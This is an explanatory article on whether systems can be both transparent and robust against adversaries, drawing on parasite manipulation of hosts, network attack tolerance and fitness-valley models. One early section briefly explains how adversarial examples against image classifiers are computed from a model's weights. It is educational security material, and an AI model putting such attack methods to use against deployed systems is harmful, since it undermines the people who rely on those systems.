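# Trade-offs between transparency and robustness in biological and engineered systems

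## What transparency and robustness mean, and how they could conflict

Transparency and robustness are properties of systems that take in information and act on it, such as an immune system, a brain, a bank's payment software or a program that sorts photographs. A system is transparent to the extent that someone with access to it can work out what it does and why, and robust to the extent that it keeps functioning when something disturbs it. Designers usually want both, but biologists, security engineers and, more recently, AI researchers have argued over whether a system can have both when the disturbance comes from an adversary. An adversary is an agent or an evolving population that gains by making the system act against its own interest or purpose.

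The argument for a conflict is that when a system's workings are easy to follow, it is also easy to see where a small interference would redirect it, so systems under constant attack should end up hard to follow. Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012), in *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control*, made this argument about the immune systems of vertebrates, whose rules they expected to be "difficult for pathogens to exploit and immunologists to understand". The biologists Read and Braithwaite raised the same possibility for the brain in 2012, asking "How much of our neural complexity is a necessary defense against manipulative invaders?" The psychologist Del Giudice (2019) explored their question at length in *Invisible Designers*. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, point out that publishing the details of a machine learning model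 can help an attacker make it malfunction. They also report the standard objection that hiding the details is security by obscurity, meaning reliance on an adversary's ignorance, which many security engineers consider a weak defence.

The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Readable systems are easier to exploit.
2. Selection by adversaries therefore favours unreadable systems.
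3. This selection accounts for the complexity of organisms and the opacity of machine learning models.

The first claim could be true and the second false, because a system under attack can respond in other ways. Del Giudice lists four families of defence for the brain, and complex signals are only one. The others keep parasites out, force them to use more resources to manipulate the brain, or make the brain's functions harder to disturb. Likewise, adversaries might favour unreadable systems but account for only a small part of a living cell's complexity. Machine learning models also pose a difficulty for the third claim, since a program trained on ordinary photographs becomes very hard to read without any exposure to an adversary.

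### Hosts, parasites and fitness valleys

In evolutionary biology, a variant's fitness is the average number of descendants it leaves, compared with the other variants around it. Hosts and parasites affect each other's fitness. A virus variant that evades its hosts' defences spreads, hosts that happen to resist it then leave more offspring, and later generations of the virus face a changed population of hosts. Biologists call this coevolution. Because a virus goes through many generations within the life of one host, Chastain and colleagues treat the host as the side that commits first. It deploys a control system, and the parasite population then has many rounds to find a way to tamper with it.

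A common way to picture the search is as a landscape in which each possible variant is a point and its height is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, mostly one small change at a time, and cannot steer it toward a distant peak. A fitness valley is a set of intermediate variants that are less fit than the starting point and separate it from a better variant. Suppose a virus has a fitness of 1, altering either of two proteins alone lowers this to 0.8, and altering both raises it to 1.5. If each alteration occurs in one copy out of a million, both occur together in about one copy out of a million million, while copies with a single alteration keep dying out. The virus may therefore take a very long time to reach the better variant. If each single alteration instead raised fitness to 1.2, the virus could get there in two easy steps. Chastain and colleagues use the term "defensive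 complexity" for control logic that creates such valleys for a parasite.

### Neural networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores for labels such as "cat" and "dog".

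The weights start out random. A training algorithm feeds the network labelled examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many repetitions, the network labels new pictures well. No engineer chose the final weights, and a person reading a list of them would learn very little about how the network tells a cat from a dog.

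An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. An attacker who has the weights can find one with much the same calculation that trained the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, and changes every pixel slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but thousands of them together can change the label. Developers often respond with adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data so that the network learns to resist them.

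### Transparent to whom

Whether a system is transparent depends on who is trying to understand or exploit it. The owner usually has the plans, can test the system at leisure, and needs to understand it well enough to repair it. A scientist starts from outside and wants a general account of how it works. An attacker may have the same plans as the owner but needs to find only one weakness. An evolving population has no plans or understanding, but variants arise, and those that happen to profit from the system multiply. Chastain and colleagues model this last case by assuming that the adversary can produce any signal the host uses but does not know what the signals do. The assumption that it can produce any signal is fairly realistic, since some viruses make imitations of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another.

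Machine learning researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. Sanderson and colleagues describe white-box attackers as knowing its inner details, grey-box attackers as knowing some of them, and black-box attackers as knowing none, so that they have to send in inputs and learn from the outputs. A black-box attacker is somewhat like a virus, with the large difference that a person can form a hypothesis and plan several moves ahead. A person can therefore get through intermediate steps that make things worse, which would stop a population moving one step at a time.

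Either of these readers can succeed where the other fails. An immunologist who has mapped a signalling pathway may be able to explain it fully, while a virus exploits the same pathway with no explanation at all. An attacker with a neural network's weights can compute an adversarial example in moments, although nobody can explain how the network recognises a cat. Chastain and colleagues offer, as part of their evidence, the great trouble immunologists have had working out the rules of the immune system. We would expect this trouble if the rules were also hard for pathogens to exploit, but it is weak evidence that they are, because exploiting a system is a different task from explaining it and often a much easier one.

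### Secrecy, complexity and random variation

Opacity, the lack of transparency, can come from secrecy, complexity or random variation. Each protects a system against different observers and fails in a different way.

Secrecy protects a system by withholding its plans, as when a company keeps its source code or a model's weights private. That protection may vanish if someone leaks the file. Owners lose little understanding of their own system, since they keep the plans. Secrecy has no obvious meaning against an evolving parasite, because a parasite never had plans to consult.

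Complexity makes a system hard to follow even when all of it is visible. A neural network with published weights is opaque in this way. Sanderson and colleagues note that one can in principle give a complete mathematical explanation of how such a network produces an output, but that with millions of parameters people find the explanation very difficult to interpret. Complexity hinders a system's owner as well as its adversaries, because an owner who cannot follow the system will also struggle to find its faults. This is a large part of why security engineers distrust complexity.

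Random variation makes each copy of a system different, or makes one copy change from moment to moment, so what an adversary learns from one case does not carry over to the next. Del Giudice raises the possibility, among the more speculative in his list, that individual animals protect their brain signalling with individualized "signatures" that an intruder would have to learn afresh in each host. A scientist could understand the general scheme even though it would be of no use to the parasite. Cryptographic keys work in a similar way. Everyone may know the encryption method, but each user's key is random and secret.

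The argument that attacks make systems unreadable is mainly about complexity, so evidence that secrecy helps a company or that random variation helps a host is not directly relevant to it.

### Robustness to noise and robustness to adversaries

Robustness also comes in two kinds. A system is robust to noise if it keeps working despite random damage, errors or fluctuations. It is robust to adversaries if it keeps working when someone who gains from its failure chooses the disturbance. A system can be very robust to one and not very robust to the other, as a well-known experiment on networks showed.

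Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes had roughly four. They grew the other by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have very few links and a few hubs have a great many. They then removed nodes, first at random and then in order from most to least connected, and tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest connected piece.

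Removing nodes at random steadily lengthened the paths in the random-link network. In the scale-free network, the average path stayed the same even with 5% of the nodes gone, because a node picked at random almost always has few links. When the scale-free network's hubs were removed first, losing 5% of the nodes doubled the average path, and at about 18% the network broke into isolated fragments. Removing the most connected nodes first made little difference to the random-link network, which had no hubs.

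One of the published figures needs a caution. Albert and colleagues found that the random-link network fell apart after losing about 28% of its nodes. A formula in *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by two of the same physicists, gives a much higher number for random losses. It starts from the idea that a network holds together as long as a node reached along one link has, on average, at least one other link leading onward. The fraction of nodes that must fail at random before the network breaks up is then

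f = 1 − 1 / (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1),

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared number. For a random-link network this reduces to 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, which is 75% with four links per node. In a scale-free network the hubs make ⟨k²⟩ very large, and the fraction approaches 100% as the network grows. The random-link network is therefore tougher against accidents than the simulation suggested. The contrast between accident and attack in the scale-free network survives the correction.

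The same physicists tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. According to the review, removing up to 60% of the nodes at random did not affect the average path length, but removing about 3%, starting with the best-connected, broke the network up. This result led to the widely repeated idea that the Internet has an Achilles' heel.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the physical Internet is not wired that way. A router, the machine that forwards traffic, can handle only so much data per second, so a router with many links can give each of them only a low speed. Long-distance cable is expensive, so operators merge traffic onto a few fast lines. As a result, the routers in the core have few, fast links, and the highly connected ones are at the edge, where losing one cuts off only its local users. They checked this against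 Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, whose operators published its exact wiring.

They also built toy networks that had identical numbers of links per node and differed only in how the links were arranged. One had hubs at its centre. Another, modelled on Abilene, could carry about 118 times as much traffic. When they deleted the routers whose loss did the most damage, one after another, the hub network collapsed and the Abilene-like network held up well. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than the intact hub network. So the number of links per node does not show whether a network has a weak point.

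The reply settles less than it may seem to, because the nodes in the earlier map were domains, meaning whole networks under a single operator, while Doyle and colleagues were writing about routers. *The missing links in the BGP-based AS connectivity maps* compared a standard domain-level map with a fuller one and found that both still collapse when the top 5% of nodes are removed, though the fuller map is somewhat more robust. Unlike a cut cable, a government order might remove a whole operator. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) models such a removal for the computers that run the cryptocurrency. The critical point comes at 5% of routing capacity if the attack targets the five largest host networks, including Amazon and Google Cloud, although most of the computers connect through the anonymising network Tor and would stay up.

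The same work also shows how much an attacker's knowledge matters. For undersea cables, the critical point is 72% to 92% when cables fail at random, 45% when an attacker targets those with the most connections, and 20% when the attacker targets those on the largest number of shortest routes. An attacker who can read the map better has to disable fewer cables. That fits the claim that readable systems are easier to exploit, but the weakness is in the wiring, and a tangled or hidden map would only make it slower to find.

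Removing parts is a crude form of attack. Doyle and colleagues distinguish components that "fail off", by dropping out of the network, from components that "fail on", by staying in it and misbehaving. The Internet's protocols route around missing machines well, but they cope far worse with worms, spam and floods of bogus requests, which use the network's working machinery against it. Similarly, a parasite that steers its host's behaviour uses the host's working nervous system against it.

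## How parasites and predators exploit simple control systems

Most of the evidence that simple control systems are easy to exploit comes from parasites that manipulate their hosts, meaning they change a host's behaviour or physiology in ways that benefit the parasite. In some animals one chemical signal controls several behaviours, so a parasite that raises or lowers that signal changes all of them at once. According to Del Giudice, manipulation has evolved independently at least 20 times, and fossil ants show that fungi and worms were already manipulating hosts 30 to 50 million years ago.

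Parasites that manipulate their hosts usually do so to get transport. Many grow up in one species and reproduce in another that eats the first, so they are more likely to reach their next host if the current one takes risks around predators. Others need their host to die in a particular place, and some use the host as a guard. When the larvae of certain wasps leave the caterpillar they have been feeding on, the dying caterpillar stays coiled over their cocoons and thrashes its head, which keeps predators away.

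### One signal, several behaviours

A virus that infects the moth *Lymantria dispar* is one of the clearest cases. Healthy caterpillars feed high in the trees at night and climb down towards morning to hide in bark or soil. A hormone that rises and falls over the day regulates this climbing. The virus carries a gene for an enzyme that inactivates the hormone. The infected caterpillar's cells make the enzyme, and the caterpillar stays up in the leaves, where it dies and ruptures, releasing virus particles onto whatever is below. The virus needs only one enzyme because the descent depends heavily on one hormone.

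Gammarids, small freshwater crustaceans that look like shrimp, show how widely a single signal can affect behavior. They normally stay in the dark and flee when something disturbs the water. Spiny-headed worms live inside them as larvae and mature in the fish or birds that eat them. Infected gammarids are drawn to light, and those carrying some of these worms respond to a disturbance by swimming up and clinging to a solid object at the surface, where birds catch them easily.

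Perrot-Minnot, Sanchez-Thirion and Cézilly (2014), in *Multidimensionality in host manipulation mimicked by serotonin injection*, asked whether the worm alters each of these traits separately or disturbs one thing that affects them all. They compared infected and uninfected gammarids on six traits: activity, reaction to light, reaction to gravity, attraction to other gammarids, use of refuges and metabolic rate. For each trait they calculated an effect size, which measures the difference between groups on a common scale. Two gammarid species infected with the same worm showed much the same pattern of large and small effects. The researchers then injected uninfected gammarids with serotonin, a substance that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Across the six traits, the effects of the injection correlated significantly with the effects of infection, so one chemical reproduced much of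 a pattern that could have come from six separate manipulations. However, six traits are a small sample, and the correlation shows only that the effects are similar in relative size.

The worms don't necessarily work by raising serotonin. An earlier review from the same group, *Investigating candidate neuromodulatory systems*, describes heavier staining for serotonin in the brains of infected gammarids, but staining shows how much serotonin cells contain, and they may contain more because they release less. The 2024 paper *Contrasting alterations in brain chemistry in a crustacean intermediate host* reports direct measurements on pooled brains from another gammarid species. Infected animals had less serotonin than uninfected ones once the researchers corrected for brain protein content. One of the two worms studied also changed dopamine levels, in opposite directions in spring and summer.

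The earlier review also describes a test of whether attraction to light helps the worm. Researchers made uninfected gammarids attracted to light by giving them serotonin and fluoxetine, an antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer. They then mixed these animals with gammarids that had received a dummy injection and let fish feed on the group. The fish did not eat more of the light-seeking animals, so attraction to light, the best-known part of the syndrome, brought no benefit on its own, at least with that worm and those fish. The worm may need several of the changes together, in which case a signal that controls all of them would be a more useful target than any single behaviour.

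Further evidence suggests that the worms interfere with something general. In *Infection with an acanthocephalan helminth reduces anxiety-like behaviour in crustacean host*, infected gammarids still flicked their tails at each electric shock, so they evidently felt it, but they did not then show the anxious behaviour that shocks otherwise provoke. A worm that affected only the response to predators would not have this effect, because a shock has nothing to do with fish or birds.

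The second result comes from Fritzsche, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Caffeine pollution changes anti-predator behaviour in Gammarus pulex similarly to manipulative parasites*. They kept gammarids for 20 hours in water with either 100 or 10,000 nanograms of caffeine per litre, the higher of which occurs in badly polluted rivers, then timed how long each animal spent in the lit half of a tube. The higher dose reduced light avoidance about as much as a worm infection did. Both effects were small, each explaining roughly 5% of the variation, and the experiment had no caffeine-free group. Caffeine did not evolve to manipulate gammarids, so the result suggests that quite crude interference can shift this behaviour. It is also a reason to interpret the serotonin experiment cautiously, because a chemical that imitates a parasite's effect need not be the one the parasite uses.

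### The jewel wasp and the cockroach

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, hunts cockroaches as live food for its larva. It stings the cockroach in the thorax, which paralyses the front legs for a few minutes, and then pushes its stinger through the neck into the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour. For several days after that it can still fly, swim and right itself, but it rarely starts to walk and does not run from a threat. The wasp leads it to a nest, lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance.

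Most of the venom that goes into the head ends up in and around the central complex, a part of the insect brain that helps to start and steer walking. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, recorded from nerve cells there while injecting venom. Average firing fell from 6.3 to 2.9 impulses per second in the first ten minutes, rebounded for about twenty minutes, and then declined for the rest of the two-hour recording. The rebound coincides with the grooming, and the long decline coincides with the onset of lethargy. In a separate comparison, nerve cells that carry signals from the head towards the legs fired about a third less in cockroaches stung four to six hours earlier than in unstung ones. Rana and colleagues concede that they have not proved that the drop in brain activity causes the drop in signals towards the legs.

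The venom contains dopamine, another signalling substance. In *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation*, Nordio, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the venom's effect dopamine explains. Insects have two families of dopamine receptor. Injecting a drug that activates the first family into the central complex made unstung cockroaches groom for much longer, but a drug that activates the second did not. Disabling both families before a sting greatly reduced the grooming it produced and shortened the loss of the escape response from the usual five to seven days to one or two.

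Dopamine explains the grooming better than it explains the lethargy, which the larva depends on. In *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa*, Borbor, Nordio and Libersat (2025) looked for a lasting change in dopamine signalling by letting wasps sting the same cockroaches twice. Even a month after the first sting, a second one produced less grooming than normal. Yet the drug that activates the first family of receptors worked as well in these cockroaches as in those that had never been stung. The receptors had recovered, so something else in the venom or the brain must have reduced the grooming. The cause of the long-lasting reluctance to walk remains unknown.

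The cockroach's control system is anatomically simple, because walking depends on one small region that the wasp can reach with its stinger. But it is a poor example of control by one signal. Besides dopamine, the venom contains substances that act like opioids, others that block octopamine (roughly the insect counterpart of noradrenaline), and GABA, which silences nerve cells.

### Toxoplasma and the rodent brain

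*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually in cats and uses rodents and other animals as intermediate hosts. Healthy rats avoid the smell of cats, but infected rats lose this aversion and may even become attracted to the smell. The parasite forms cysts in the brain that release an enzyme needed to make dopamine, and infected nerve cells in a dish release more dopamine than uninfected ones.

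Raising dopamine alone does not reproduce the effects of the infection, although the behaviour appears to be controlled by one signal. Uninfected rodents given L-DOPA, a drug from which the brain makes dopamine, become more anxious and explore less, whereas infected rodents were less anxious and explored more in several experiments. The L-DOPA work did not test the reaction to cat urine, so dopamine may still contribute to the attraction. Researchers also disagree about how much other behaviour the infection changes. *Investigating candidate neuromodulatory systems* cites an experiment in which infected rodents became attracted to cat urine while their learned fear, wariness of new things and general anxiety stayed normal.

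The attraction to cats seems to need a second route, at least in males. The parasite invades the testes and stimulates testosterone production. According to Del Giudice, there is evidence that the extra testosterone alters the regulation of the gene for vasopressin, another signalling substance, so that cells in the medial amygdala make more of it. This increase seems to play a key role in the attraction.

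The comparison with gammarids can't establish that the rodent's more complicated brain forces the parasite to do more, because the two hosts differ in almost everything, including size. Elaborate manipulation occurs mostly in small animals such as ants and snails, and a small body is also easier to dose. The rodent shows that a parasite can change a behaviour even when several signals are involved in it.

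### Why parasites act on shared hubs

Serotonin and dopamine are hubs, meaning that many different processes depend on each of them. Cells also have hubs inside them. A cell picks up many kinds of signals at its surface but relays them through far fewer internal messengers, which in turn affect many genes and proteins. Cyclic AMP is one of these messengers. The two families of dopamine receptor that matter in the cockroach act partly by raising or lowering its level, and some bacteria that live inside cells secrete compounds that alter its level, which changes the proteins the cell makes. Another hub is NF-κB, a protein that controls genes for immune defence and for signalling between nerve cells. Toxoplasma releases an enzyme into its host cell that leads to NF-κB activation.

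By acting on a hub, a parasite or predator can cause many effects with one change. Hubs also vary little between species and over very long periods. Del Giudice points out that this stability makes it easier for parasites to evolve specialised ways of interfering with transmitters and hormones. Unrelated groups of parasitic animals have evolved to act on similar neural pathways.

Parasites can also influence their hosts' behaviour through the immune system. A parasite has to disarm or evade its host's defences to survive, and immune cells also send signals to the brain that make a sick animal move less, eat less and lose interest in mating. A parasite variant that changes these signals to protect itself may alter the host's behaviour as a side effect, which selection can then build on. One fluke, for example, causes its snail host to release an immune signal that suppresses egg-laying, which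 leaves more energy for the fluke.

Interfering with a hub also causes many changes that are of no use to the parasite, and it may kill a host that the parasite needs alive. The effect can also depend on whether the hub's activity is raised or lowered. Serotonin mimics the effects of infection in gammarids, but Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*, found that a brain fluke lowers serotonin activity in its fish host. Cells can sometimes compensate for interference, as when one gene-regulating protein takes over from another that a parasite has blocked. Del Giudice suggests that parasites are likely to respond to this redundancy by acting on the core regulatory processes that have no substitute, which he calls "knots". This resembles an attack on the hubs of a scale-free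 network, except that a parasite usually keeps the hub running.

Hubs make good targets because so much depends on them, and this would be true even if their inputs were too complex to understand. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that centralised control is easy to exploit than that readable control is.

### False cues and blind search

An adversary can also exploit a simple rule from outside the body by producing the cue that triggers it. When tropical ants are infected with the roundworm *Myrmeconema neotropicum*, their abdomens turn from black to bright red. The ants climb into patches of red berries and hold up their abdomens, which resemble the fruit, and fruit-eating birds swallow them. The control systems of both the ant and the bird fail. The bird's fails because a red, berry-sized object is enough to make it peck. A bird that also checked for smell or firmness would be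 harder to fool, but would probably feed more slowly. Cuckoos exploit other birds in a similar way, using cues that trigger parental care.

Parasites inherit whatever variants happened to work, so their methods of controlling hosts often look odd to a neuroscientist. An experimenter could make a mammal more aggressive by raising the level of one immune signal in one region of the brain, whereas the rabies virus invades many regions and changes several such signals. Toxoplasma cysts turn up in most parts of the rodent brain, including parts with no known connection to the smell of cats. *Ophiocordyceps* fungi may control ants through an equally unexpected target. *The First of Us* links the behaviour of infected ants to a fungal peptide that binds a scramblase, a protein that moves fats from one side of a cell membrane to the other.

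Even the jewel wasp, which reliably finds a cockroach's brain, seems to use a search routine. *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* describes sense organs on the stinger that may help the wasp recognise the brain, since the stinger enters the neck at a different point and passes through different tissue in each attack. Rana and colleagues cite an experiment in which wasps attacked cockroaches whose brains had been removed. The wasps kept probing the head, often for more than ten times as long as usual.

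Some parasites respond to conditions inside the host. The gut bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella enterica* can detect a rise in the host's stress hormones, and they react by growing faster and switching on genes that make them more harmful. Of the cases here, this comes closest to tracking a host's internal state, but it is a fixed reaction to one signal.

### Manipulation or illness

An infected animal may behave strangely just because it is ill, and this behaviour may happen to benefit the parasite. Such cases provide little evidence about whether parasites evolve to exploit simple control systems, so it matters how many of the examples are like this.

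Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, discusses *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives in the abdomen of paper wasps. Infected workers, which popular accounts call zombies, desert their nests, gather in groups, survive the winter and visit other nests in spring, where the parasite can infect the young. Starks and two students inserted 2-millimetre pieces of sterile nylon thread into the abdomens of healthy workers, originally to measure the cost of an immune response. Of 13 workers with an implant, 6 deserted their nests, compared with 1 of 13 that were only handled. If the implant had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time (two-sided exact test). Part of the original data is also missing, so Starks offers the result only as a pilot observation. Still, it suggests that an inert object can set off the first steps of the syndrome. Uninfected females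 of the same species also sometimes leave their nests, gather and overwinter, so the parasite may only need to trigger something the wasp already does.

Starks calls this passive manipulation and proposes it as the default assumption until experiments show that the parasite sends a signal of its own. His suggested tests include applying extracts from the parasite without an implant, to show whether it contributes anything chemical. Comparing hosts that carry different numbers of parasites might also help. If infection merely triggers an existing response, additional parasites should make little difference once the response has started, but if the parasite secretes a controlling substance, more parasites might produce a stronger effect.

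Parasites may also change a host's behaviour by physically damaging its nervous system. Kotsyuba and Dyachuk (2026), in *Parasite-Induced Changes in the Nervous System of the Shore Crab Hemigrapsus sanguineus*, found that the cysts of a fluke compress and distort many of the crab's nerve fibres. This damage could cause abnormal behaviour without any chemical manipulation.

The evidence that parasites manipulate their hosts is stronger for the spiny-headed worms that infect gammarids than for most other parasites. Early in an infection, while the larva cannot yet survive in a predator, these worms can make gammarids less likely to be eaten. The review *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms* reports that this effect later reverses. In at least five species, once the larva is ready to be passed on, the predators in which the worm can mature eat more infected gammarids or other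 hosts. Illness would not explain why the change happens when it benefits the worm. The same review notes that researchers have rarely shown this much for other groups of parasites.

The worms' control is nevertheless fairly crude. In *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*, Jacquin, Mori and colleagues (2014) found that mallards, in which this worm matures, ate a disproportionate number of infected gammarids. But part of the altered behaviour occurred in response to cues from any type of predator, including those useless to the worm. The living worm also seems to cause only some of the changes. In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset killed worms inside living gammarids with a laser, and the hosts returned only partway to normal.

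*Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* describes how an ant infected with the lancet liver fluke leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto a petal or leaf during the cool hours, when grazing mammals are more likely to swallow it. The behaviour is temporary and reversible, and a single larva in one part of the nerve centre below the gullet is enough to cause it. The timing also suggests that the fluke does more than make the ant sick, since the effects of illness alone would be unlikely to start and stop with the temperature.

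Gut microbes can produce serotonin, dopamine and other transmitters, and some researchers have suggested that they steer their hosts' appetites for their own benefit. The biologists Johnson and Foster objected in 2018, in an argument that Del Giudice sets out, that many competing strains live in a gut. A strain that used energy to change the host's diet would have to share the resulting food with competitors that had used none. Unless special conditions apply, strains that do not manipulate the host should outgrow one that does, so the effects of gut microbes on behaviour are more likely to be by-products of their competition for growth. A jewel wasp does not have this problem, because the cockroach it subdues feeds its own larva. A control system may therefore be easy to redirect and still go unexploited, if no adversary could keep enough of the gain to make up for the effort.

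## Models in which complexity protects a host from tampering

A virus can keep a moth caterpillar in the treetops by inactivating one hormone. If the caterpillar's descent depended on several signals, and interfering with only some of them left the virus worse off, this manipulation would have been much harder to evolve. Chastain and colleagues built a mathematical model of a host protected in this way. Other biologists have simulated hosts and parasites evolving together to see what kinds of control system the hosts end up with.

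### The signal-tampering game

The model is a game between a controller, which represents the host, and an adversary, which represents a population of parasites. The controller's sensor turns a cue from the environment, such as a sign that bacteria are present, into internal signals. A control logic, meaning a fixed list of if-then rules, then turns the signals into a response. The adversary can raise or lower any of the signals, but it cannot directly change the cue or the response. The controller does best when nothing interferes with the signals. The adversary's fitness can depend on the response in any way, so a manipulation that helps the adversary need not harm the controller by the same amount.

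With two signals the adversary has nine options, and Chastain and colleagues compare two lists of rules. Under the simple list, the adversary benefits from lowering the first signal or raising the second, and benefits most from doing both. A parasite population can therefore reach the best manipulation in two beneficial steps. Under the more complex list the best manipulation is the same, but changing either signal alone makes the adversary worse off, so the population has to cross a fitness valley to reach it.

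The idea behind the general version comes from cryptography. In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency that, for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. Chastain and colleagues wanted a biological equivalent, in which the host adds signals one at a time and each addition multiplies the parasite's work. With n signals, they set the adversary's fitness at

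- 1 if it alters none of the signals,
- 1 − δ if it alters some of them,
- 1 + s if it alters all of them,

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and s is positive. The direction of each change does not matter. With ten signals there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of raising, lowering and leaving alone. Only 1,024 of them alter every signal and so benefit the adversary, and all the others except "change nothing" lie in the valley.

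These rules require little computation. Chastain and colleagues count the logic gates needed, where a gate is one elementary operation such as AND or OR. For n signals, the rules use n gates to check whether each signal has its normal value and n − 1 to combine the results. The total is 2n − 1, or 19 gates for ten signals and 59 for thirty. Any system that acts on signals can be fooled by some set of false ones, and these rules put that set as far as possible from the adversary's starting point.

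### Why the wait grows exponentially

The proof concerns parasites that have taken the first step into the valley. Such parasites appear at most Nμ times per generation, where N is the parasite population size and μ is the chance that one parasite mutates. Each has a fitness of λ = 1 − δ, so it leaves fewer than one offspring on average. Its line must last about n − 1 more generations for its descendants to alter the remaining signals one after another.

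Lines like this usually die out quickly. After n − 1 generations the average number of surviving descendants is λⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that there are any at all cannot be larger than that average. So at least (1/λ)ⁿ⁻¹ parasites, on average, must enter the valley before one of them founds a line that lasts long enough. Dividing by the rate at which they enter gives the waiting time in generations, leaving out constants:

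waiting time ≥ (1/λ)ⁿ⁻¹ / (Nμ).

Even if each mutation alters several signals at once, the adversary's wait is still exponential in n. With three signals per mutation, for example, the line has to last a third as long. If a mutation could alter a fixed share of all the signals, one or two steps would be enough, but the chance of such a mutation would shrink exponentially as n grew.

Suppose that parasites in the valley have half the normal fitness (λ = 0.5) and that one enters it per generation (Nμ = 1). With ten signals, the wait is at least 2⁹, or 512, generations, which is just under a year and a half for a parasite that reproduces once a day. With thirty signals, it is at least 2²⁹, or about 5.4 × 10⁸, generations, which is about 1.5 million years for the same parasite. A parasite population a thousand times larger would cut both waits by a factor of a thousand, but the host could make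 up for this by adding ten more signals.

The bound favors the adversary because it counts only survival. The line must also acquire the right mutations while it survives, and these are rare. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) model the whole process for parasites that reproduce without exchanging genes. They estimate that when two mutations are needed, a parasite with the first one has a probability of about μs/δ of producing a successful double mutant line. With a million parasites, a mutation rate μ of one in a million, a benefit s of 0.1 and a cost δ of 0.5, the wait is roughly five million generations, compared with two under the bound above.

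The protection depends heavily on how deep the valley is. If partial tampering reduces fitness by only 1%, the bound for thirty signals falls from 5.4 × 10⁸ generations to 1.3. In the more complete calculation, Weissman and colleagues find that a fitness reduction smaller than about √(μs), or 0.03% with the figures above, has no effect on the crossing. Two mutations would then take roughly 3,000 generations instead of five million. They conclude that large populations can cross even wide valleys quickly when the intermediate variants are close to neutral, but note that very little is known about which landscapes are typical in nature.

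Very large parasite populations are a problem for the argument even when the valley is deep. In *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, an earlier version of the same paper, Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012) concede that a population produces double mutants immediately once its size N exceeds about 2s/(πμ²). With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and s = 0.1, this threshold is around 640 million parasites. They add that parasites could then subvert the complex two-signal rules faster than the simple ones. This seems doubtful as a general result, because a population of that size would also produce double mutants immediately under the simple rules, but the complex rules would no longer give the host much protection.

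### Ways around the valley

The theorem shows that a protective set of rules exists, but not that any real immune system works this way. A parasite could also avoid the difficulty in several ways.

A parasite may benefit from partial tampering. If altering one signal helps it even slightly, it loses no fitness in taking the first step. Chastain and colleagues' own example, viruses that imitate cytokines (the signalling proteins of immune cells), suggests that this is common. A virus that made a harmful imitation would lose out to its rivals, and mutation would tend to destroy the gene for a useless one. That viruses keep these genes suggests that altering one signal already helps them.

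A small gain of this kind could still keep a parasite from finding a larger one. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models a population that can either acquire an immediately useful mutation or cross a fitness valley to a more useful pair of mutations. How often it crosses depends on the number and depth of the valleys and the size of the immediate gains. A host might therefore do fairly well with rules that allow parasites some minor tampering.

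A fitness valley may also exist only some of the time. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) distinguishes valleys in which the intermediate variants are unfit in every phase of a changing environment from valleys in which an intermediate is temporarily fit. Partial tampering might benefit a parasite in some of the host species or conditions it encounters, but the strict valley in the theorem requires partial tampering to fail in all of them.

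Parasites may also recombine, or exchange genes, though Chastain and colleagues assume that they do not. Recombination can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also break up a successful combination. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, calculated the net effect when an adaptation needs two mutations. Recombination speeds up the crossing at rates below roughly the benefit s and slows it down at higher rates. In one of their examples, with 100 million individuals and s = 0.05, the crossing was about 20 times faster at the best recombination rate than without recombination, and about 200 times slower when recombination was frequent. If single mutants do substantially worse and recombination is frequent, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population is in effect unable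 to cross.

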